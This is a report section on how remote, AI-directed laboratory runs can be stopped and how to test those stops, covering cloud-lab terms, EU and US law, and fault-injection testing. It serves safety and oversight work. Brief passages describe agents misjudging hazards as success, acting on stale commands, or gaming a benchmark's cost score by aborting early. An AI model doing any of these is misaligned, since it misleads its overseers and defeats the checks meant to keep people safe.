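Researchers can also design recipes so that less is lost when a campaign ends early. They can still use the finished plates if each one contains its own reference samples, but if the only reference samples are on the last plate, an early stop may make all the others useless. Testing the most important conditions first also reduces the loss when someone stops a campaign halfway.

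## Who can stop a remote experiment and what the law requires

Any of several parties might stop a campaign partway through: the scientist who ordered it, a technician beside the robot, the company that runs the laboratory, the AI provider or a government inspector. Each sees a different part of the experiment, and the one who understands a problem best may have no way to stop the machine. The table describes a typical cloud laboratory, and its times are rough estimates.

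| Who | What they can see | What they can stop | How fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientist who ordered the run | The plan, the results and sometimes live data | Work not yet ordered; after that, they have to ask the laboratory | Seconds for unordered work, minutes to days for a request |
| On-site staff | The room, the instruments and instructions on a screen | Any machine within reach | Seconds if they are in the room |
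| Laboratory operator | All instruments, queues and accounts | One run, one customer or the whole laboratory | Minutes if someone is on duty |
| AI provider | The text that enters and leaves its model | The model, and with it any new decisions | Seconds, but with no direct effect on the instruments |
| Public authority | Usually nothing until someone reports a problem | The laboratory's work, by legal order | Hours to days |

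### Cancelling an order at a cloud laboratory

Emerald Cloud Lab, a company in California, runs experiments that its customers write in its software. According to *CancelProtocol*, the documentation for its cancellation command, customers can cancel an experiment only while it is still in their cart, before they confirm the order. The command cannot cancel an experiment that is waiting for a free instrument.

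Emerald Cloud Lab's *ECL Terms of Service Agreement* (2023) gives customers no further right to stop work. If customers end the agreement, Emerald cancels their waiting experiments but not their running ones. Neither document specifies how a customer can ask the staff to stop a running experiment, or whether the staff must agree.

The customer may still be able to watch the experiment. *Emerald Cloud Labs*, a page by the research group McPherson Lab, lists live data from experiments in progress as a feature of the service. A scientist who realises at 9 p.m. that she specified the wrong buffer could then watch the experiment run to the end with that buffer, unless someone at Emerald reads her message and intervenes.

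Emerald's terms also restrict the service to people who use its interfaces, and forbid scripts that access it repeatedly "beyond its intended use" without written permission. An AI agent that submits its own experiments would probably need that permission, but a person could submit an experiment that an agent designed. In either case, the laboratory can call a human account holder.

In March 2026, Ginkgo Bioworks, whose laboratory ran GPT-5's protein experiments, announced the launch of Ginkgo Cloud Lab, a separate service that customers use through a web browser (Ginkgo Bioworks, 2026). The company's *Full API Reference for AI Agents* gives agents two calls, one that lists the services and one that places an order. Neither lets an agent check on, change or cancel an order, although some services take up to four weeks.

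After placing an order, the agent receives a link to a payment page. Leaving that page without paying is the last simple way to drop the order. If the agent finds an error an hour after payment, its user has to contact Ginkgo. The reference does not explain whether Ginkgo would then stop the work.

Ginkgo Bioworks also installs automated systems at customers' sites. Its *General Terms & Conditions* (2025), which apparently cover these systems, have no clause on halting a run. Its *Equipment Terms* (2025) require the customer to keep the site safe and to let only qualified, trained people use the system. The customer's staff can then stop the machine themselves, so the missing clause matters much less than it would for a remote order.

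### Who is there at night

A remote customer depends on whoever is in the building, and much of the work happens outside office hours. The Taipei Times (2022) reported that Friday night was Emerald's busiest time of the week, because scientists scheduled experiments to run over the weekend. During the visit it described, no scientists were in the laboratory, only a few staff who loaded reagents and samples by following instructions on their screens.

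Emerald appears to have more specialised people on duty at night as well. An undated job advertisement, Emerald Cloud Lab's *Scientific Operations*, is for troubleshooters with at least four years' experience, and the hours include a night shift. Neither the advertisement nor the terms of service states how many people work a shift, how quickly they respond, or whether a technician may stop a run without asking a manager. Ginkgo's reference for agents does not cover night staffing.

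People on site can see when a machine malfunctions, but they may not know when an experiment is going wrong. Transcriptic, an early cloud laboratory, kept about 20 devices in each of its plexiglas enclosures, where a robot moved plates from one device to the next, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019). Someone looking through the plexiglas would notice a dropped plate but not a plate with the wrong contents, because it looks like any other. A technician can stop an experiment with that problem only if a screen shows what should be happening and which results are a reason to stop.

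At some facilities, even a scientist with her own stop button would be too slow to prevent a lot of data from being collected. Ferreira da Silva, Moore and colleagues (2024) report in *Shaping the Future of Self-Driving Autonomous Laboratories Workshop* that the X-ray laser LCLS-II can collect as much data in 30 seconds as used to take an hour, while its operators typically need minutes to adjust an experiment. If an operator took five minutes to decide, the laser could collect as much data as used to take ten hours. The workshop's participants wanted both automatic shutdown under abnormal conditions and human oversight of critical safety decisions. A laboratory can have both if the software stops the run and a person decides whether it may resume.

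### What the operator may halt without consent

Emerald has much wider powers than its customers. It may cancel any experiment for any reason once it has given notice. An e-mailed notice takes effect when Emerald sends it, whether or not the customer receives it, so a sleeping customer cannot delay a stop. Emerald may also inspect experiments and samples for safety and immediately destroy or return any that it considers a risk.

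When Emerald suspends a customer's account, her waiting experiments stay in the queue, but Emerald may let her running experiments finish. This is sensible, because an experiment stopped halfway can be harder to clean up than a finished one. However, someone who reports a dangerous customer and hears that Emerald has suspended the account still has to ask whether the instruments have stopped.

Companies that make DNA to order keep similar rights. Twist Bioscience's *Supply Terms and Conditions* allow it to cancel any order for biosecurity or biosafety reasons. Thermo Fisher Scientific may refuse an order or involve the authorities if the material could have both peaceful and harmful uses. Emerald's terms allow the company to disclose a customer's data at a government body's request, but do not require it to report a danger on its own initiative.

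These clauses all permit the company to stop an experiment. They protect it from a customer's complaint afterwards, but they do not require it to watch for danger or to act within a certain time.

### What the AI provider can stop

An AI provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic can cut off an agent within seconds of deciding to. It may be able to see the text that reaches its model, including the experiment's aim and any results the agent has read, but it normally cannot see the instruments or send them commands. Suspending the agent would therefore have much the same effect as the expired login in the sputtering study, where the recipe kept running without the agent.

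A suspension can remove a safeguard if the run relies on the agent to end it, as Song's qPCR did. When a provider suspects misuse by an agent that already has equipment running, it might do better to refuse new experiments while still letting the agent read instruments and send stop commands. But the provider would have to recognise a stop command, which is difficult because "Set valve 3 to zero" may end one experiment and cut off the cooling in another.

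The provider could call the laboratory instead. It would have to know which laboratory the agent is using, and somebody there would have to answer. Neither Emerald's terms nor Ginkgo's reference for agents includes a procedure for such a call.

### A concern that appears halfway through a run

Screening before a run can miss a danger that shows up only in the results. Suppose an agent is testing variants of a harmless laboratory bacterium to find one that grows faster. A few control wells contain a common antibiotic that should kill all the variants, so nothing should grow there. Six hours into a 20-hour incubation, something is growing in three of these wells. Someone may have forgotten to add the antibiotic, another organism may have got in, or the variants may have become resistant.

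The agent might be the first to see the numbers, but since its goal is growth, it could score these wells as a success. The software in the RoboChem-Flex campaign similarly accepted yields of zero as valid results. An agent that gets its data only at the end, as GPT-5 did at Ginkgo, would learn of the growth 14 hours later. On-site staff see a closed incubator, and the scientist may be asleep. The operator's software could raise an alarm, but only if someone had already listed growth in these wells as a reason to stop. The laboratory should therefore ask for a list of alarming results and the name of a person to call before it accepts a biological run.

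It's less clear who should decide what to do. A university would probably turn to its biosafety officer. Emerald's terms leave the decision to the company, without naming a role or setting a deadline. The customer knows the organism best, but she may have caused the problem, perhaps deliberately, so the laboratory should ask for her opinion without giving her a veto. A technician at 2 a.m. probably can't tell resistance from a missing reagent, but she can block the next steps and leave the diagnosis to a specialist in the morning.

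The bacteria in the wells keep growing after the robot stops, as long as they are warm and have nutrients. Sealing the plate and moving it to a refrigerator would slow most laboratory bacteria almost to a halt while preserving the evidence. The staff then have to find everything else the bacteria may have reached, including used pipette tips, copies of the plate and the frozen stock. They also have to retrieve any tips the robot has dropped into ordinary waste.

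Emerald's right to destroy or return a sample does not fit this case well. Destroying the sample immediately removes the hazard but also the best chance of identifying it. Returning it sends a possible danger out of the building and, if the customer designed it on purpose, gives it back to someone who should not have it. Keeping it may also be difficult, because Emerald's laboratory operates at biosafety level 2, the second of four levels. Customers promise that their experiments will not generate anything that needs a higher level. If one does, Emerald can claim compensation, but the material is still in a laboratory that was not built for it.

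The data also need protection, because the genetic sequence of a dangerous variant could help someone make it elsewhere. A full suspension cuts off the customer's access to Emerald's system but does not recover results that she or her agent has already downloaded. The biosafety plan Haibo Chen has suggested for AutoDNA would have to cover the samples and the data as well as the pause.

### Mistaken and malicious stops

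One way to address these gaps is to let many people stop a run. A stop usually costs much less than the harm it might prevent. If stopping wastes a $2,000 experiment but could prevent $200,000 of damage, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of that damage is above 1%. By that standard, even someone with a vague suspicion of danger should stop the run.

However, the calculation assumes that a stop affects only one run and that stopping does no harm itself. Suppose a shared laboratory has 20 active runs, and 100 people each make one mistaken stop a year. If every stop ruins all the active runs, the laboratory loses 2,000 runs a year, worth $4 million. If each person can stop only the run that worries them, it loses 100 runs, worth $200,000. The laboratory can therefore afford to let many people stop experiments only if each stop affects few runs.

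Malicious stops are harder to deal with. A competitor with a stolen password could interrupt someone's experiments for weeks. An attacker who understood the chemistry could do worse by stopping the stirrer or the cooling at a critical moment. To prevent this, a remote stop should start the shutdown sequence prepared for the current step rather than let the sender choose which devices to switch off. The laboratory can also issue keys that permit stopping but not starting or changing a run, so that a thief could still ruin experiments but could not make anything.

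Requiring two people to approve a stop would block many malicious stops, but it would also delay genuine ones, sometimes beyond the process safety time. A second approval makes more sense for decisions that can wait, such as destroying a sample or resuming a run after a biosecurity hold. Anyone in the room should be able to use the emergency stop alone. Requiring a second person there would add little protection, since an intruder next to the robot could damage it without the button.

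People's willingness to stop a run also depends on what they could lose if they are wrong. Emerald limits its liability to what the customer paid for the experiment and accepts no responsibility for lost or damaged samples, so the company loses little from a mistaken stop except the customer's goodwill. An employee may be more worried about losing her job. A written rule protecting anyone who stops a run in good faith would help, and in Europe the law already provides similar protection in emergencies.

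### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them in use. Where appropriate, the overseer must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

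These duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, will probably not cover most AI-directed laboratories. The Act classifies many systems as high-risk because of their use, and its list includes hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure, but not planning or running laboratory experiments. An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an assessment by an outside body. An agent that only writes experimental recipes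 would not meet this condition, but an AI supervisor that decides when to cut off the feed to a reactor might, if a manufacturer sold the reactor with that function.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. An agent that a university builds for its own robot fits this description. A general-purpose model such as GPT-5 or Claude doesn't, because its developer offers it for all kinds of work. According to the Act's preamble, other AI systems remain covered when researchers use them. A company that uses one agent for both research and routine production would also find it hard to claim that the agent is solely for research.

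Removing this exemption would change little, since an agent that plans experiments would still not be on the list of high-risk uses. To bring such agents under Article 14, lawmakers would have to add laboratory work to that list, perhaps only for experiments with dangerous organisms or chemicals.

There is also some doubt about whether the equipment must stop along with the AI system. If the button ends the agent while its script keeps the pump running, the flask may not be safe. It seems reasonable to read "safe state" as including the equipment the agent controls. No court has ruled on this, because the duty is not yet in force.

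Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, including reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. These duties don't specifically require a developer to stop a customer's experiment.

### European rules for machines and workplaces

The EU's Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It keeps the requirements for normal and emergency stops, and adds rules for mobile machines that work autonomously. A person supervising such a machine must be able to stop it remotely, and must receive enough information to know what it is doing and when to intervene. These mobile-machine rules would apply to a robot that drives between benches carrying samples, but not to a bolted-down arm.

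A laboratory can have duties under the Regulation even if it sells nothing. If it links a robot arm, a liquid handler and a reactor so that they work as one unit, it may count as the manufacturer of the whole assembly. It is then responsible for making the stop controls work across the linked machines.

The Regulation exempts machinery specially designed and built for research and for temporary use in a laboratory. The Machinery Directive has the same exemption, which the European Commission interprets narrowly in its guide to the directive. Under that interpretation, the exemption covers equipment for one particular project but not machines that stay in the laboratory for general research. A cloud laboratory with permanent robots would probably have to comply, while a rig that a doctoral student assembles for six months of use might not.

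Workplace law covers some of what this exemption leaves out. Directive 2009/104 requires employers to provide work equipment with a control that stops it completely and safely, whether or not the machinery rules apply. Under Directive 89/391, workers who face serious and imminent danger and can't reach their superior must be able to take appropriate steps themselves, and their employer may not penalise them for it unless they were careless or negligent. This protects a night technician who shuts down a smoking reactor, but not a customer watching it from home, because she is not the laboratory's employee.

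### American rules on laboratories and unattended work

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 14 for laboratories. The main rule for chemical laboratories is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) laboratory standard (29 CFR 1910.1450), which requires each employer to have a chemical hygiene plan that identifies which operations need prior approval. An employer could put every overnight run by an AI agent in that category, but the standard does not require this and has no provision on stopping an automated experiment.

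*Prudent Practices in the Laboratory*, a National Research Council handbook (2011), gives more specific advice on unattended work. Researchers should design overnight experiments so that a failure of electricity, cooling water or inert gas does not release hazardous substances. They should leave the lights on, post a sign describing the experiment and the person to contact, and, if appropriate, have colleagues check on it. OSHA has a non-mandatory appendix of recommendations based on the handbook.

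The handbook assumes that the person on the sign designed the experiment. If an agent wrote the recipe at 1 a.m. and the robot started it at 1:05, that person may never have seen it. Before each new recipe runs, a laboratory that follows the advice should give its contact person a readable summary of the recipe, including its hazards and how to stop the run.

OSHA is stricter with chemical plants. Its process safety standard (29 CFR 1910.119) requires written procedures that define when an emergency shutdown is necessary and make qualified operators responsible for it. This is close to what an AI-directed laboratory needs, but the standard applies only to large quantities of hazardous chemicals, such as 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of many flammable liquids and gases, so very few laboratories fall under it. A laboratory could adopt the same rule voluntarily, with a page of shutdown procedures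 for each type of run.

Employers also have a general duty to protect their employees from recognised hazards that could cause death or serious injury. An employer may violate this duty by leaving a reactor unattended when it could burst while a cleaner is nearby. An employer does not violate it if an overnight run only ruins a customer's samples, or if the run sends a risky product to someone outside the company.

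Government inspectors are unlikely to stop a run in time. A federal OSHA inspector who finds an imminent danger asks the employer to remove it, and if the employer refuses, the agency has to go to court. California's inspectors can prohibit the use of a dangerous machine on the spot. Emerald's terms place its laboratory in California, so the state's inspectors would presumably have this power there. But they would first have to know about the problem and travel to the building.

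Federal rules require laboratories, with some exemptions, to register before possessing certain pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. If an experiment unexpectedly produced one, the laboratory would have to secure the sample and involve the authorities. The antibiotic-resistant bacterium in the earlier example would probably not be a select agent, so the laboratory would have to decide for itself how dangerous it was.

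None of these American or European rules gives the scientist who ordered a remote experiment a right to have it stopped. She needs a contract in which the laboratory promises to stop a run on request within a stated time. Emerald's standard terms contain no such promise, so a customer with a hazardous or irreplaceable sample would have to negotiate one before sending the sample.

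## Testing whether a stop works

Before a laboratory can promise customers a stop within a stated time, someone has to measure how long its stops take. The test run must resemble a real one but do no harm if the stop fails.

### A rehearsal with water

In the flask example, water can replace both chemicals while the pump, heater and stirrer run as before. Water does not react, so a small electric heater inside the flask has to supply the heat that the reaction would have produced. In a litre of water, about 35 watts gives a rise of half a degree a minute, ignoring heat loss. The laboratory's stops should not be able to switch off this added heater, since no command can switch off a reaction. The added heater needs a separate cut-off in case the test goes wrong.

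The tester then triggers each stop at each stage. Five stops (pause, cancel, abort, emergency stop and the 75 °C interlock) and six stages (filling, heating, feeding, waiting, cooling and unloading) make 30 trials. The tester should write down the correct outcome of each trial beforehand, because some stops are meant to leave part of the experiment running. A cancel during the feed should let the feed finish, and an abort should leave the stirrer turning.

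Timing continues until the flask is in its safe state. In the earlier example, the orchestrator accepted an abort within a second, but the mixture took 12 minutes to cool. The measurements should come from instruments outside the control system, such as a second thermometer and a balance under the feed bottle. A balance that reads to 0.1 g takes six seconds to register a flow of 1 mL a minute, so timing the pump more precisely requires a flow sensor.

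A camera can show when a robot arm stops moving. Agilent's *Emergency stops*, a manual page for a robot that handles laboratory plates, warns that the arm may keep moving under its own momentum after someone presses the emergency stop button. The tester should also release the button while a move is queued and check that the arm stays still. An added button needs the same testing as the original, and Omron, which makes mobile robots, requires customers who add their own emergency stop to verify it before the robot enters service.

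Some figures in a stopping time come from data sheets or settings rather than tests. Ding and colleagues label the times for their two-legged robot as specified, configured or measured. For the flask, the closing time on the valve's data sheet is specified, a watchdog's 30-second limit is configured, and the delay until the feed bottle stops losing weight is measured. The data sheet describes a new valve, so a measured closing time should replace the specified one wherever possible.

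The slowest trial matters more than the average. But even after 20 trials under the same conditions, the next stop has a 1 in 21 chance of being slower than all of them, which is another reason to leave the 50% margin.

### Breaking one part at a time

A stop that works when nothing else is broken may still fail when it is needed, so the tester repeats the trials with one part broken.

| Fault | How to cause it during the feed | Correct result | How a bad system could seem to pass |
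| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network cut | Unplug the cable to the pump | The pump stops when its permission to run expires | The dashboard shows "stopped" while the pump runs |
| Sensor frozen | Repeat the last temperature while the flask warms | A separate temperature switch stops the pump at 75 °C | The repeated readings have new timestamps and look fresh |
| Orchestrator crashed | End its process | A watchdog switches off the pump and heater; the stirrer and cooling stay on | The orchestrator restarts and resumes the feed after the test |
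| Agent unresponsive | Suspend its process | Limits and human stop commands work without it | The agent wakes up later and sends old commands |

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a study of faults in AI agents' software, describes a way to cause some of these faults without changing the agent's code. A small program called an interceptor sits between the agent and its tools, where it can delay a reply by about 15 seconds, corrupt it or return an error. It also records every fault in a separate file. Without this record, a tester could mistake a fault that never occurred for one that the system handled well.

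Some of the most useful faults to test with are false reports of success. The simulated robot tests in *BT-Agent* (2026) include actions that report success although the robot has not completed them, to see whether the agent checks the result. The laboratory equivalent is a driver that replies "pump stopped" while the pump keeps running. An orchestrator fails this test if it relies on the reply without also checking the bottle's weight.

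To test how a system handles repeated faults, a tester should cause the same pump fault twice with different volumes and check that the robot requests human help the second time. RoBridge recognises a repeat by the type of error and the device or setting it came from. Möller and colleagues left out the text of the error message because it contains volumes and times that change with every run. If the test used identical volumes, software that compared the whole message would also pass.

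Testing all 30 combinations in all five conditions (healthy, plus the four faults) would require 150 trials, which would take 375 hours if each were run ten times at 15 minutes a run. A more practical programme tests the 30 combinations once in a healthy system, then tests all five stops once under each of the four faults at the two most dangerous stages. That is 70 trials, or about 18 hours. The laboratory can use the time saved to repeat tests of the most important stops.

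### What a simulator can show

A simulator can cover many of the remaining combinations, including those too dangerous to try. MathWorks' *Conduct Fault Sensitivity Study on Warehouse Robot* describes how engineers inject faults into a simulated robot's control system to find out which ones trigger its emergency brake. A laboratory could vary the temperature of a simulated reaction and the delay of the stop in thousands of runs overnight to find the temperature above which a stop comes too late. Simulation is also good at finding mistakes in the software's logic, such as a shutdown in the wrong order or a duplicate command that stops the next campaign.

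A simulation cannot show that a real valve closes, because the simulated valve closes whenever the program sends the command. It also repeats its designers' mistakes. The simulator in the sputtering study had the same swapped gas labels as the machine, and a simulated reaction leaves out any side reaction that nobody knows about.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real controllers or devices to a simulated experiment, so it can test some hardware conditions that a full simulation misses. For example, a real pump controller could receive temperatures from a simulated runaway, and the test would include the controller's actual communication delays. The test still could not reveal a leaking valve if the pump were not connected to any liquid. Zhang and colleagues want every report on a simulated replay to identify the hardware conditions that the replay did not test.

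### How often to test

A stop that passes its first test can break later without anyone noticing, since nobody uses it in normal work. For a rarely used stop, the average probability of failure on demand is about

PFD = λT/2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until a test or an emergency, and T is the time between tests. The chance that the stop is broken is zero just after a successful test and grows to about λT just before the next one, so the average is about λT/2. The formula holds when λT is small and any fault found in a test is repaired.

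If λ = 0.02 a year, or one hidden failure in 50 years, the average probability that the stop is broken is 0.01 with yearly testing and about 0.0008 with monthly testing. If the flask's cooling fails once every five years, it would fail while the stop is broken about once in 500 years with yearly tests and once in 6,000 years with monthly tests.

That improvement depends on how much of the stop each test covers. A monthly test might confirm that a relay clicks but not that liquid stops flowing. If it finds 90% of the possible failures, and the other 10% stay hidden until an overhaul after ten years, the average becomes

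0.9 × 0.0008 + 0.1 × 0.02 × 10/2 ≈ 0.011

This is slightly worse than a thorough test once a year. A sensible schedule combines quick monthly checks with a full test every year.

A second, separate stop helps less if one cause, such as damp in a shared cabinet, can disable both. If two relays each have a PFD of 0.01 and fail independently, both are broken in roughly 0.0001 of emergencies. In one of their calculations, Ding and colleagues apply a conservative allowance of 10% for common causes. With that allowance, the figure for the two relays rises to about 0.001.

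The formula also does not cover software bugs. If a driver update breaks the abort command, the command fails from then on, however recently someone tested it. The laboratory should therefore repeat the relevant trials after every change to the software, the wiring or the shutdown sequence, even if no scheduled test is due.

### What a run of successes proves

If a stop fails with probability p each time, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the largest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the results. This bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. It is about 10% after 30 successes in a row and about 1% after 300.

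Showing that a stop fails less than 0.1% of the time would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 250 years at one trial a month. Engineers therefore rely on component data to assess very reliable stops. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens reference design in which the parts that detect an emergency stop and process the signal have a combined dangerous failure rate of about 5.9 × 10⁻⁹ an hour, or roughly one every 19,000 years.

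The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real emergencies. Three hundred presses in one afternoon can show that the design works, but they are little evidence of whether a valve will begin to stick after eight months. If one of the 300 trials fails, the bound rises only from 1% to about 1.6%, but the laboratory should still find the cause, fix it and start counting again.

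### Athena's stop, timed

Few self-driving laboratories seem to publish measured stop times, but Fabian and colleagues have published detailed measurements for a rescue robot called Athena. They switched its wireless emergency stop 1,000 times in each of five settings and recorded the delay between the handset and the motor supply.

| Setting | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance at top speed during the longest delay |
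| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear view, 12 m | 8 ms | 29 ms | 4 cm |
| Behind a pillar, 3 m | 8 ms | 113 ms | 17 cm |
| Through a glass door, 12 m | 8 ms | 62 ms | 9 cm |
| Through a stone wall, 12 m | 33 ms | 128 ms | 19 cm |
| Clear view, 12 m, slow LoRa radio only | 249 ms | 268 ms | 40 cm |

The distances follow from the robot's top speed of 1.5 metres per second. The average delay is the same behind the pillar as with a clear view, but the longest delay is almost four times as long behind the pillar, so the average alone would have hidden the difference.

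However, these delays measure the time until the power came back on after a release, not until it went off. Fabian and colleagues chose this direction because the voltage takes time to fall after a cut, and because the robot's automatic cut-off after 300 milliseconds of silence could have affected the result. This makes sense for measuring the radio link, which carries both messages in the same way, but it is a weaker test of the stop because a power switch stuck on might go unnoticed. The measurement also leaves out the time the robot takes to stop moving after its motors lose power.

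If none of the 1,000 switchings in a setting failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for that setting is 0.3%. This bound applies only to the radio link at distances of up to 12 metres, and the user in a laboratory may be two floors away. A laboratory that copies the design should trigger the stop from the places where its staff stand and time the cut with a sensor on the moving part.

### Six faults at Carnegie Mellon

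Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University deliberately caused faults in a laboratory that an AI agent controlled through the Model Hardware Standard. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* identifies the agent as Claude Opus 4.8. It coordinated a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras to measure how a response changes with dose. According to noze, the researchers tested six conditions: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved.

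This is good evidence that the system checks its surroundings before it starts, since it would not start while the emergency stop was active. The trial did not test a stop during a run, such as pressing the button while the arm carries a plate. The result of such a test might depend on how the devices receive their commands. The arm's scheduler reads job files from a folder, so deleting a file after the arm has started moving may have no effect.

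Six successes are also a small sample. The 3/n approximation is too rough for so few trials, and the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 39%. Even that bound assumes all six trials tested the same fault, when each tested a different one. Repeating each fault 30 times in mid-run, with every stop succeeding, would give an upper bound of about 10% for each fault.

Universal Robots and Automata, a laboratory automation company, are also early users of the standard. Universal Robots' *Testing Agentic Physical AI on UR Cobots* explains that devices use the standard to declare their limits, interlocks and emergency stops. An agent can learn from the declaration that a stop exists, but somebody still has to press it. Automata (2026) demonstrated recovery from a plate in the wrong slot. Its software detected the error, requested a remedy from Claude and assessed the answer before replanning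 the run. Anthropic plans to build more safety evaluations with its partners and to publish findings from the preview when it makes the standard open source.

Ordinary operation can test some checks without anyone causing a fault. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) counts the requests that software refused or deferred during a real campaign in which an agent made 465 tool calls. These requests included three repeats of an identical call, three requests for a sample already in the queue, two attempts to set up a campaign that already existed, and one attempt to inject a sample before a person had enabled the agent. The checks caught real mistakes, but a count of refusals cannot show how many bad requests got through. Measuring that requires a test with a known number of bad requests.

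Some of those checks run in the agent's process and others on the instrument's computer. In one case, the instrument's computer refused a request because someone was operating the instrument through the manufacturer's software. To test the checks on the instrument's computer, a laboratory should send it a forbidden request directly, as a faulty or replaced agent might.

### L3-Bench

Each of these tests uses its own faults and measures, so their results are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues propose a common test, L3-Bench, for laboratories whose software adapts a running experiment to its measurements. They have defined the tasks and measures, but the full results are pending.

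The tasks in L3-Bench are diluting samples, titrating (adding a liquid gradually until a measurement reaches its target) and recovering from faults. The faults include displaced labware, a slipping grip, a cap that is unusually hard to turn and a communication timeout. L3-Bench scores the whole attempt, from when the task is submitted until it is completed or safely ended, so a successful grasp earns nothing if the experiment fails.

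Its main safety measure is the share of operations that exceed at least one limit, including during waits. A one-second excess counts as much as an hour-long one, so laboratories would also report the duration. For the stop itself, Zhang and colleagues want to measure the share of hazardous actions that the software intercepts, the share of normal actions that it wrongly blocks, and the time from a failure to the safe state. They also want a record of how many hazards the test presented, because a system may have no accidents only because it met no hazards.

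L3-Bench also scores the physical result and the cost in time:

cost = elapsed time + a × retries + b × human interventions

Before the test, the laboratory sets the number of minutes added for each retry (a) and each intervention (b). If a is 5 and b is 30, an attempt that takes an hour, with two retries and one intervention, has a total of 100 minutes. An agent could keep its total low by aborting at the first difficulty, so the comparison separates completed attempts from aborted ones.

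The plan includes trials with the safety software switched off to find out what it contributes. These trials take place only in simulation or in hardware-in-the-loop tests that have passed a risk assessment, and physical interlocks stay on in the hardware tests. A laboratory that adopts the plan would therefore still need separate trials, such as the rehearsal with water, to show that its interlocks work.
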